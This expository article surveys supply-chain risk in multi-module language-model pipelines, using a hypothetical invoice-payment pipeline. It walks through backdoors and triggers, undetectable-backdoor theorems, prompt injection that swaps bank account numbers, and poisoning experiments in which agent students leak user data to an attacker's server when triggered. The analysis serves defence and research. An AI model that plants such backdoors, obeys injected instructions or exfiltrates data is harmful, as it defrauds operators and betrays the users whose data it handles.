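# Supply-chain risk in multi-module language-model pipelines

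## How a multi-module pipeline is built and who supplies its parts

Many commercial products that use large language models contain more than one. An accounts department, for example, may use one model to plan the work, a search component to find the relevant records, a second model to read documents, a third to check the result, and an ordinary program to act on it. Each of these parts is a module. A module can be a model together with its prompt, tools and settings, or a supporting part such as a search component or a store of past messages. Modules form a pipeline when the output of one becomes the input of another.

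Different companies often supply a pipeline's modules, and still others supply the prompts, the connecting code and the services that carry messages. Supply-chain risk is the chance that one of these suppliers, or someone who has broken into one, plants behaviour that the operator does not want. The operator is the party that runs the finished pipeline and bears its consequences. Ordinary software has the same problem with borrowed code libraries. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that AI systems inherit this problem and add new dependencies on training data, third-party models and plugins. Models are also harder to check than libraries, because a programmer can read a library's source code line by line, but nobody can yet read a model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and say what the model will do on every input.

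The concern predates the language models. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier or downloads a finished one. They trained road-sign classifiers that were about as accurate as an untampered one on ordinary photographs but mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the stop signs had a small sticker on them. Work on language-model supply chains followed in 2024. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, used "compound AI systems" to mean systems with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, retrievers and tools. Colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of enterprise applications already used retrieval and 30% used multi-step chains. Their list of open problems included one short item on security. Wang,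 Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, a research agenda from April, divided the supply chain into three layers. By November, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, had listed twelve risks along it. Of the 59 security papers they reviewed, 19 dealt only with the model and 24 only with ChatGPT.

### One invoice through five modules

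A hypothetical furniture maker pays a few hundred invoices a month through a pipeline of five modules, each from a different supplier. A timber vendor e-mails the company an invoice for €18,600.

The planner, a general-purpose model from a large laboratory, reads the notice that a document has arrived, together with the company's standing instructions for invoices. It then writes a list of steps and is allowed to call the other four modules. The retriever, which comes from a search company, uses the planner's query to search the furniture maker's files and returns the purchase order, the delivery note and the contract with the timber vendor. It has read-only access to these files.

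The next module is the extractor, a small model from a firm that specialises in scanned documents. It reads the invoice and writes a record with six fields: vendor name, invoice number, order number, amount, due date and account number. It has no tools. The checker, a model from a second laboratory, reads that record and the retrieved files and writes an approval or a rejection with a reason, so it can stop a payment but not start one. The executor, from a payments company, is the only module that holds the bank credential. It reads the approved record, fills in a payment order and sends it to the bank.

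Only the extractor reads the invoice, and the checker works from the extractor's record. The checker can compare the name, order number, amount and due date with the company's order and contract, but neither document contains bank details, so the checker accepts the account number without verifying it.

Two more companies are involved in the pipeline without supplying a module. One is a consultancy, which joined the five parts. The other runs the API router, a service that handles calls to the two laboratories' models by forwarding each request to whichever model suits it best. Operators use a router mostly to save money. Zaharia and colleagues described one routing method that matched the quality of the best single service at up to 90% lower cost.

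### What is inside a module

The planner treats the extractor as a single component that takes in a document and returns six fields. But the extractor has nine parts, and quite a few people can alter them. The hashes in the table are short fingerprints computed from files, and any change to a file changes its hash.

| Part of the extractor | Who can change it | Would the operator see the change? |
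|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whoever trained the base model, whoever fine-tuned it, whoever stores the file | On its own machines, yes, if it compares hashes; the hash gives no clue to what the change does |
| Adapter: a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model | Module developer or integrator | As for weights, provided the operator knows that there is an adapter |
| Chat template: the text and code that arrange instructions, documents and replies into the single input the model receives | Anyone who packages or repackages the model | Rarely; the prompt on the operator's screen stays the same |
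| System prompt: standing instructions that precede every input | Integrator, sometimes the module developer | Yes, if it holds the text; some hosted modules keep theirs secret |
| Wrapper: code that builds the input and processes the output | Integrator | By code review, if it gets the source |
| Tools and permissions | Integrator grants them; the supplier of a tool can change what it does | The list of permissions, yes; new behaviour behind an old tool name, usually not |
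| Memory: notes and past cases that the module reads back | Anyone whose text ends up in it, vendors included | Only by reading the store |
| Hosting | The company that runs the machines | Only indirectly, from different answers |
| Updates | Whoever publishes the new version | Yes, if it fixes the version; a hosted service can change under the same name |

An operator who inspects "the model" will probably check the component in the first row and perhaps the one in the fourth. The chat template deserves more suspicion than it gets. NIST describes a system prompt as instructions that developers often put before the model's other input. The template determines how the two are joined, so a party that controls it can change what reaches the model without changing the weights or the prompt.

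Integrators compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, which creates a different problem. Hu and colleagues point to attacks in which the original model is clean but the compressed copy carries planted behaviour, so an operator who tests the published weights learns rather little about the copy in use. They also cite evidence that attackers can easily get past the security scans of public model collections.

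An operator can judge a module that runs on someone else's machines only by its behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists versioned logs among the core components of an agent (a model that plans and acts through tools), along with memory and tools that have only the permissions they need. With such logs, the furniture maker could establish that the extractor answered differently in March than in February, but not why.

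### Three parties who might plant something

The nine parts can be grouped by which of three outside parties can reach them. The module developer trains, writes or hosts a module. The integrator joins modules into a product by writing prompts, wrappers, routing rules and configuration. A company that repackages someone else's model for others also counts as an integrator. The intermediary carries messages between modules, or between a client and a model provider. In the invoice pipeline, the consultancy is the integrator and the router is the intermediary.

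| Party | What it controls | What it can see | How long a planted change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module developer | The inside of its own module: weights, adapter, often the chat template; if it also hosts the module, everything about it | After delivery, nothing, if the operator runs the module without network access; every input to that module, if the developer hosts it | As long as that version stays in use, perhaps through later fine-tuning; a developer that hosts can switch the change on and off |
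| Integrator | Prompts, wrappers, routing, permissions and the choice of modules | The whole design; live traffic as well, if it keeps logs or maintenance access | Until somebody rewrites that prompt or code; it can survive the replacement of the model behind it |
| Intermediary | Messages on their way: it can read, alter, drop or delay them, or send them to another model than the one requested | The full text of every message that it handles, unless the endpoints encrypt it | Only while traffic runs through it, message by message, unless an altered message ends up in memory or in a payment |

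*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a review of threats to compound systems, divides the parties differently, into hardware manufacturers, platform owners, owners of training data, model owners, owners of the data that users submit, and software developers. This list suits the review's focus on leaked secrets and attacks through hardware, but it has no separate category for the party that writes the prompts and decides what each module may do. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups model developers and prompt engineers together as contributors of "artifacts" (data, models, prompts and code). In the literature it collected, 218 papers dealt with risks in artifacts, compared with 11 on the platforms that host and serve them and 8 on the tools for building and deployment. By that count, researchers in 2024 knew much more about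 bad models than about bad intermediary services.

Any of the three parties may be dishonest, or may be honest but have lost control of its systems. The extractor does the same thing to the invoice in both cases, but the remedies differ. Gu and colleagues examined the second case for the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of 39 ready-made models that was popular in 2017. An outsider could edit the public page that pointed to a model, break into the server that held the file, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. A hash on the page exposes a swapped file if somebody checks the file against it. Gu and colleagues found one model whose published hash did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that its author had simply been forgetful. Another 22 entries had no hash.

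Neither a hash nor a digital signature protects against a dishonest developer, because the file is exactly the one the developer meant to deliver. An honest developer that learns of a break-in has good reason to warn its customers and publish a clean version, whereas a dishonest one will deny the problem, and its next version may still have it. An honest developer can also deliver a compromised model unknowingly. The extractor's developer, for example, may have fine-tuned a base model in good faith after someone earlier in the supply chain had tampered with it. NIST cites research in which planted behaviour survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.

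### Redirecting a payment without the right to pay

Suppose the extractor's developer is dishonest. The extractor copies five fields from the timber invoice correctly but writes a different account number in the sixth. The planner passes on the complete record. The checker approves it because the name, order number, amount and due date match the company's files. With that approval, the executor instructs the bank to send €18,600 to an account that the developer controls. The extractor never had a payment tool or a credential, and the modules that had them used them as the integrator intended.

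Permissions do not prevent this, because they control which actions each module may take, and here the harm comes from an altered value. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls such attacks emergent because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone. Chu adds that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that runs through another. That seems too strong as a general claim. In the invoice pipeline, a checker with a list of account numbers that an employee has confirmed by telephone will catch the altered digit string, even though the fault lies in the extractor.

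The design has no trust boundary between the extractor and the checker. A trust boundary is a point in a pipeline where a rule checks or restricts incoming material because the operator does not trust its source. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, uses the term more widely, for any place where content, authority or state passes between entities with different privileges or different claims to trust. It lists the passages from outside content to a model's input, from a retriever or memory store to an agent, from one agent to another, from an agent to its tools, and from a public registry to the developer who downloads from it. The invoice pipeline has most of these. The integrator put a rule at one of them, the approval that the executor requires, but that rule checks only who approved the record, not where the account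 number came from.

The list of confirmed accounts helps with vendors the company already knows, but not with new vendors or vendors that change banks. It also makes the company dependent on whatever fetches the entry from the list. If that is the retriever, the company must trust a second supplier to be honest. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, suggests requiring a person to confirm sensitive values such as bank accounts. It also concedes that employees cannot reliably verify invoice details at scale, so the requirement is probably workable only for accounts the company has never paid before. The company could also label every value with its source, which is the idea behind information-flow control.

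### Backdoors and triggers

If an extractor altered every account number, the operator would soon find out because unpaid vendors would complain. A supplier who wants the change to go unnoticed would instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a feature of the document, a date or a combination of circumstances. Injected behaviour is the general term for anything a supplier or outsider has planted against the operator's wishes, with or without a trigger. For example, a consultancy could write a prompt that always favours one vendor's offers.

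Gu and colleagues stated the problem precisely for a customer who tests a model before accepting it. The customer has a set of test cases, D, and accepts the model if its accuracy on D reaches some threshold, a*. The attacker wants a model that satisfies

accuracy on D ≥ a*

and that also gives, for every input x that contains the trigger, a different answer from the one an honestly trained model would give. The two demands do not conflict so long as D contains no triggered inputs. In their experiments with handwritten digits, when the backdoor turned one chosen digit into another, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the planted mislabelling failed on no more than 0.09% of triggered images. A more ambitious backdoor, which turned every digit into the next one, failed on 0.56% of triggered images on average. They did this without access to the customer's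 test cases.

More testing is a weak defense against backdoors. Suppose the furniture maker tests the extractor on 500 old invoices, and the trigger occurs by chance in one invoice out of 10,000. The probability that at least one of the 500 contains the trigger is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. If the developer picks a trigger that never occurs by chance, the probability is zero. There are also theoretical constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

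Retraining a backdoored model on clean data is a better defence, but it may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier for American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained classifier was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker that triggered the backdoor. For a classifier without a backdoor, the sticker reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Strengthening the backdoor before retraining lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a careful customer might notice. These results come from small image classifiers that the customer only partly retrained, and the percentages do not carry over to language models.

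Delay also helps the attacker. Truong-Le and colleagues stress that an attack can be planted in one component and activated much later in another. If an extractor passes its acceptance test in January and starts misbehaving in October, the operator has nine months of good results suggesting that it is sound.

### Planted components and hostile documents

An outsider with no connection to any supplier can target the same account number. *A2AS* describes an attack in which someone hides an instruction in an otherwise ordinary-looking invoice, and the assistant processing it replaces the vendor's bank account with the attacker's. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in its input data as if it were an instruction from its operator. NIST attributes the problem to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, in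 which a database runs user input as a command. NIST also distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, where the text is in a document or web page, such as the invoice.

Prompt injection can falsify a value as precisely as a planted extractor can. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a banking example in which the agent chooses the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount, because injected text misstated the sum of an earlier transaction. In another example, the injected text makes the agent use a different tool, which would be easier to spot in a log.

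For the furniture maker, a prompt injection and an extractor with planted behaviour differ in where the fault is. After a prompt injection, the hostile text is still in the invoice, where an investigator can find it, and all five suppliers may be honest. The attacker can affect only the documents it manages to send, unless its text is stored in memory. Some defences work on the document. *A2AS*, for example, proposes putting invoice content between markers and telling the model that the marked text is untrusted. These markers don't help when the extractor has planted behaviour, because the timber invoice contains no hostile text. Changing the supplier removes the planted behaviour but leaves the company open to injection, because the new extractor also receives instructions and data through one channel.

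Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks can overlap. A planted extractor could write an instruction into a text field of its record, and the checker might follow it, which would be prompt injection from inside the pipeline. Chu gives the example of a malicious server that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and hides instructions in the tool descriptions. The supplier planted those instructions, but they work only because the model follows text it should have treated as data. Truong-Le and colleagues classify such attacks by their decisive mechanism: prompt injection if the attack depends on the confusion of instructions with data, a backdoor if a trigger activates something implanted, and a supply-chain attack if a reusable package or dependency is essential. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted e-mail could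 expose company data without any click by the user. EchoLeak involved no dishonest supplier, and by that rule it was prompt injection.

### What an attack success rate measures

Experiments on these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches its goal. This rate depends heavily on how the study defines that goal. Suppose researchers run 100 triggered invoices through the pipeline, the extractor alters 90 account numbers, and an improved checker stops 60 of those. The attack success rate is 90% if the goal is to alter the account number, but 30% if the goal is to steal money.

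Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail. They consider two rates comparable if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparisons can be affected by the criterion for success, the mix of attack goals, the attacker's resources, and the judge, often another model, that decides whether a trial counts. The rule for repeated attempts can matter more than any of these. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a paper may report either 10% or 65% as its success rate.

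Chouldechova and colleagues write about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and exclude attacks that need access to the weights. The difficulty seems at least as great for backdoors, because evaluating a backdoor requires two rates, one with the trigger and one without. If an extractor redirects 95% of triggered invoices but also 3% of the others, then at 300 invoices a month about nine unintended vendors go unpaid, and one of them will call the accounts department.

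## What theory says about composition and hidden behaviour

Eight parties could plant something in the invoice pipeline: the five module suppliers, the consultancy, the company behind the router, and the firm that trained the base model inside the extractor. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or of having lost control of its systems, and that these chances are independent. If p is the probability for one party and n the number of parties, all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one is not sound is therefore

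1 − (1 − p)^n

which comes to 7.7% for eight parties and 18% for twenty. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure surely differs between a large laboratory and a small firm. The period matters too. If 1% is the risk in a single year, eight parties over five years give 33%.

For the furniture maker, 7.7% is too high in one respect, because a bad part does harm only if it can influence a harmful action. The retriever returns files that contain no bank details, and the checker can only approve or reject, so neither can redirect the timber payment without help. Excluding these two leaves six parties and lowers the figure to 5.9%. The company could also have its own program compare each account number with the list of confirmed accounts just before the record reaches the executor. Then only the executor's supplier and the consultancy could redirect a payment to a known vendor on their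 own, and the figure would fall to 2.0%.

The formula also understates the danger when suppliers have something in common, because their parts are then more likely to go bad together. This correlation doesn't raise the chance that at least one part is bad, which would fall from 7.7% to 1% if a single company were behind all eight. But all eight would then go bad at once, leaving no sound part to catch the fault. Under independence, the probability that all eight are bad is 10^−16. Operators may not know that their suppliers have a company in common, since a contract with an extractor firm need not name the base model.

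### Three extractors and a vote

Redundancy can turn the same arithmetic in the operator's favour. Suppose three extractors from different firms read every invoice, and a short program accepts an account number only if at least two of them agree on it. Exactly two are bad with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. Together these make

3p² − 2p³

or about 0.03% at p = 1%, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with one extractor. For theft even this is probably too high, because two bad extractors would also have to write the same wrong number.

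The benefit of voting depends on the extractors failing independently. Suppose all three firms fine-tuned the same base model, and a backdoor in that model survives the fine-tuning. Let c be the probability that the base model is bad, and q the probability that a firm's own work is bad. The vote then fails with probability c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³), which is at least c. In the table below, each extractor has a total risk of 1%, and only the shared portion changes.

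| Portion of each extractor's risk that comes from the common base model | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

If the extractors share a tenth of their risk of failure, the vote is four times as likely to fail than if they failed independently. If they share all of it, the second and third extractors add no protection. They also add none against a failure in a router that carries all three answers or in the program that counts the votes. A hostile document is another shared cause of failure, since one injected instruction may corrupt the answers of three uncompromised models at once.

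### Why component tests do not establish a safe pipeline

A company could test each module thoroughly and still know little about the pipeline. Suppose the extractor adds a harmless mark to a few records, and the executor pays a different account whenever a record has this mark. The extractor passes its tests because all six fields are correct. The executor passes because the testers give it records without the mark. Payments go to the wrong account only when the two modules work together. This is called conjunctive activation, which means harmful behaviour that appears only when two or more individually harmless parts are combined. Researchers have also produced it in experiments.

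A test result covers only the inputs the tester used. In a pipeline, one module's outputs become another's inputs, so a dishonest supplier of the first module can choose what the second receives. Guarantees compose when they cover every input. If the extractor can produce only records of a certain form, and the executor acts correctly on every record of that form, the two are safe together. Programmers can sometimes prove such a property for a short piece of ordinary code, but five hundred successful test invoices don't prove it for a model.

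Testing the modules in combination helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight modules have 28 pairs, 56 triples, and 247 combinations of two or more. Each time a supplier updates one module, 7 pairs and 21 triples need testing again. The operator can instead run the whole pipeline, which includes every combination at once, but the test inputs must still trigger the behaviour. If the extractor marks one invoice in 100, and the executor reacts to the mark only under a second, independent condition that also holds one time in 100, the reaction occurs about once in 10,000 invoices. As with the rare trigger in the extractor's acceptance test, a test on 500 invoices would trigger the behaviour only about 5% of the time. About five of the 500 records would carry the mark, but nobody would have a reason to object to it.

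Defences have a similar problem. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) conclude that defences at single points rarely compose, and they list compositional security as an open problem. In their example of private data, protection against a model memorising its training data does not stop a retriever from returning too many documents, and access rules on the retriever do not protect a secret written into a system prompt. Their conclusion is a judgement based on the literature rather than a theorem, and the theorems on hidden behaviour mostly concern single models.

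### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell approvals to applicants.

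The formal definition uses an honest training procedure, Train, and a dishonest one, Backdoor, which returns a classifier h and a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h(x′) is the opposite of h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier made by Backdoor from one made by Train. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition has two versions, depending on what the inspector can see.

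An inspector with query access can send inputs to the model and read its answers, like an operator whose module runs on the supplier's machines. For this kind of inspector, the theorem covers every training procedure for classifiers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer only if there is one.

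Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if they have the weights. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help someone without the key make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check itself, so anyone who reads the weights may well notice it.

The second version also gives the inspector the weights and the training data. The proofs for this version are much narrower, covering only two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In the first kind, known as random Fourier features, the hidden layer applies cosine functions with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The backdoor is undetectable if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum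 computers. The second kind uses ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

In the Fourier case, the dishonest firm tampers only with the random numbers. It can run the prescribed training program on the client's own data and prove that it did so, but the client still gets a backdoored model unless someone also certifies the randomness. This backdoor is harder to keep secret than the signature-based one because its key is the difference between the original input and the altered one. Anyone who sees one such pair can trigger the backdoor on other inputs.

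Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. An operator would probably notice that training had no effect on the model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights can also survive training.

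### Extensions towards larger networks and language models

A network with one random hidden layer is much simpler than a document reader, and later papers have tried to cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the guarantee that inspectors with the weights can't detect the backdoor to networks trained by any method. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Text can't be adjusted slightly the way the last digits of a number can, so for language models the paper uses ideas from steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. The guarantee requires the honest supplier to obfuscate its models too. Suppliers don't normally do this, and known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for practical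 use. An operator could reasonably refuse an extractor just because it was obfuscated.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in image classifiers of kinds used in practice, including vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proof again assumes that sparse PCA is hard.

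That proof compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one to which the researchers added random noise. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a model. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noisy model gives the same classifications as the clean original, so a sound detector must accept it. That seems right for a detector that only checks for backdoors. But an operator can also reject any model whose weights don't match the published ones, and it loses little if this excludes a harmless noisy copy.

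Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a stronger guarantee for deep networks that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor instead lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. The network must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n input numbers into m, its later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The best possible test for the backdoor then has an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the first layer reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, the advantage is about 0.1. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that they made the model.

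Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than those the key provides. The tampering remains undetectable, but it gives the dishonest trainer no advantage over an ordinary attacker. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements a version of the mechanism but lists the hardness reduction, which ties it to the lattice problem, among the parts still missing.

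*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites one construction closer to present-day language models. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claimed that even someone with the weights could not elicit the hidden behaviour, which is different from claiming that no one could detect its presence.

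### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Undetectable backdoors would be less worrying if operators could remove them without detecting them first. The 2022 paper proposed one method, averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This neutralises triggers that change the input by less than the range the averaging covers. A supplier that knows this range can design a trigger that exceeds it.

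*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't depend on the size of the trigger. The paper compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. Its introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each query looks random on its own, so all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

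The same idea applies to a supplied model. The operator queries the model at random inputs, where a backdoor must be rare if the model is accurate at all, and uses its responses to work out the answer for the input it cares about. The operator needs only query access and doesn't have to trust the supplier, but it does need to know something about the task. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

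Reading an account number doesn't seem to be such a task, because the extractor's answers on other vendors' invoices contain no information about the digits on this one. The method looks more promising for a module that scores credit risk from a table of figures, provided the true relationship between the figures and the risk is simple enough.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender the easier job of deciding whether a particular input is a trigger, rather than judging the model as a whole. They describe this as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs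 from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender repeatedly learns from small samples of the model's answers what the answer on the suspect input should be, takes a majority vote, and compares the result with the model's actual answer. A rare trigger helps this defender because most of its samples are then unaffected by the trigger, whereas in an acceptance test a rare trigger helps the attacker.

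The results change when computing power is limited. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, it can also be defended efficiently, and some classes are easier to defend than to learn. For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so this negative result seems more relevant to language models than the positive ones.

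The positive results also require the attacker's method to work for a trigger chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. A dishonest extractor developer chooses its own trigger, so these guarantees don't directly protect the furniture maker. In the hand-washing paper, by contrast, the attacker may choose the input, but the distribution and the correct answers come from nature.

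### Backdoors planted through training data

In the newest reply, a preprint of October 2026, Kaneko argues that a backdoor planted only through the labels in training data cannot have cryptographic protection. Many attackers in the literature use this method. Instead of changing the weights directly, they add training examples that pair triggered inputs with the bad answer, and ordinary training installs the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat that training to get a model that recognises the trigger. A trigger rule too hard for this defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install.

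Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one test, the trigger depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other test, a secret key involved all 16 positions in a way that is hard to learn. Both sides' models stayed near chance, at about 50%, although the attackers' models had largely memorised their training examples.

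The argument assumes that the defender has the weights and a supply of labelled examples, including some with triggers, which is a strong assumption before anything has gone wrong. Kaneko also tried to get the examples from the backdoored model, using an existing method for reconstructing triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one string of text or two strings together. The defender needed more examples as more strings had to appear together, and with ten strings the method mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

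Kaneko's result covers only models that detect triggers themselves, and excludes systems in which something outside the model does this. In the invoice pipeline, the extractor could detect the trigger and add a mark that the executor reacts to. Studying the executor's weights would not reveal the extractor's rule for adding the mark. Kaneko treats such cases as a matter of controlling what crosses the network boundary.

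### How far the theorems apply to real backdoors

The theorems prove that a sufficiently skilled supplier could plant certain backdoors. They do not estimate how many models contain one, nor do they imply that scanners must fail on the backdoors people actually plant. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made with poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces inside the model. Some published data-poisoning attacks use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers. Given labelled examples, Kaneko's defenders learned to recognise these triggers about as accurately as the attackers' models did. Experiments are needed to determine how well practical scanners do without such examples.

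The proofs also describe what happens as networks grow without limit, so they don't establish how much computation an inspector would need for a particular extractor with, say, 3 billion weights. Most of the proofs concern classifiers, whereas the modules in a pipeline write text and call tools.

In the 2022 constructions, the attacker must also be able to alter the input. The extractor's developer could use such a backdoor to redirect the timber payment only if it also controlled the vendor's invoice, perhaps by selling its service to a dishonest vendor. A cruder backdoor triggered by a date would work without an accomplice, but none of the undetectability proofs cover it.

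Undetectability also means only that a backdoor cannot be found by inspecting the model. Checking account numbers against the list of confirmed accounts would stop a false one even if nobody ever found the backdoor that produced it.

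## Experiments with a malicious module developer

Several research groups have tested backdoors in language models by acting as the dishonest developer. They poison a model's training data or alter its weights, give the model ordinary work, and count how often the planted behaviour appears. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues ran one of the broadest of these experiments in *Malice in Agentland* (2025). They later revised the paper and presented it at a conference in May 2026.

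### Agents that learn from poisoned traces

Developers often teach a small model (the student) to act as an agent by training it to imitate traces, which are step-by-step records of what a larger model (the teacher) saw and did. Boisvert and colleagues examined three ways to attack this process. An attacker can supply some of the traces, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or control a web page or tool that the teacher encounters while collecting traces. In the last case, which they call environment poisoning, the attacker never touches the training data.

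In each experiment, the attacker wants the student to send the user's personal details, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server whenever the trigger appears, and to work as usual otherwise.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the students on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests with the tools of a shop or an airline. The shop version has 115 test tasks, and the students learned from about 4,000 successful traces. In WebArena, an agent operates simulated websites through a browser. The test set had 165 tasks, and the standard training data had about 45,000 steps. The attack succeeds on a task if the agent sends the data to the attacker's address. The students in the table had 7 or 8 billion weights.

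| Student's training data | Benchmark | Poisoned share | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | τ-Bench shop | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean traces | τ-Bench shop | 0% | 41.7% | – |
| Traces from a dishonest supplier | τ-Bench shop | 5% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Traces from a poisoned environment | τ-Bench shop | 5% | 43.8% | 100% |
| None | WebArena | – | 0.6% | – |
| Traces from a dishonest supplier | WebArena | 25% | 17.0% | 100% |
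| Traces from a poisoned environment | WebArena | 2.3% | 16.3% | 91.7% |

Much smaller amounts of poisoned data also worked. In the shop, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 caused a leak in 1% of tasks, but 100 caused one in 97%. On the web, the attack began to have some effect at 225 poisoned steps, and with 454, or 1% of the data, it succeeded 99.1% of the time. Larger students were no safer. When 5% of the data was poisoned, a student with 3 billion weights leaked data in 47% of the shop tasks, and students with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights did so in more than 99%.

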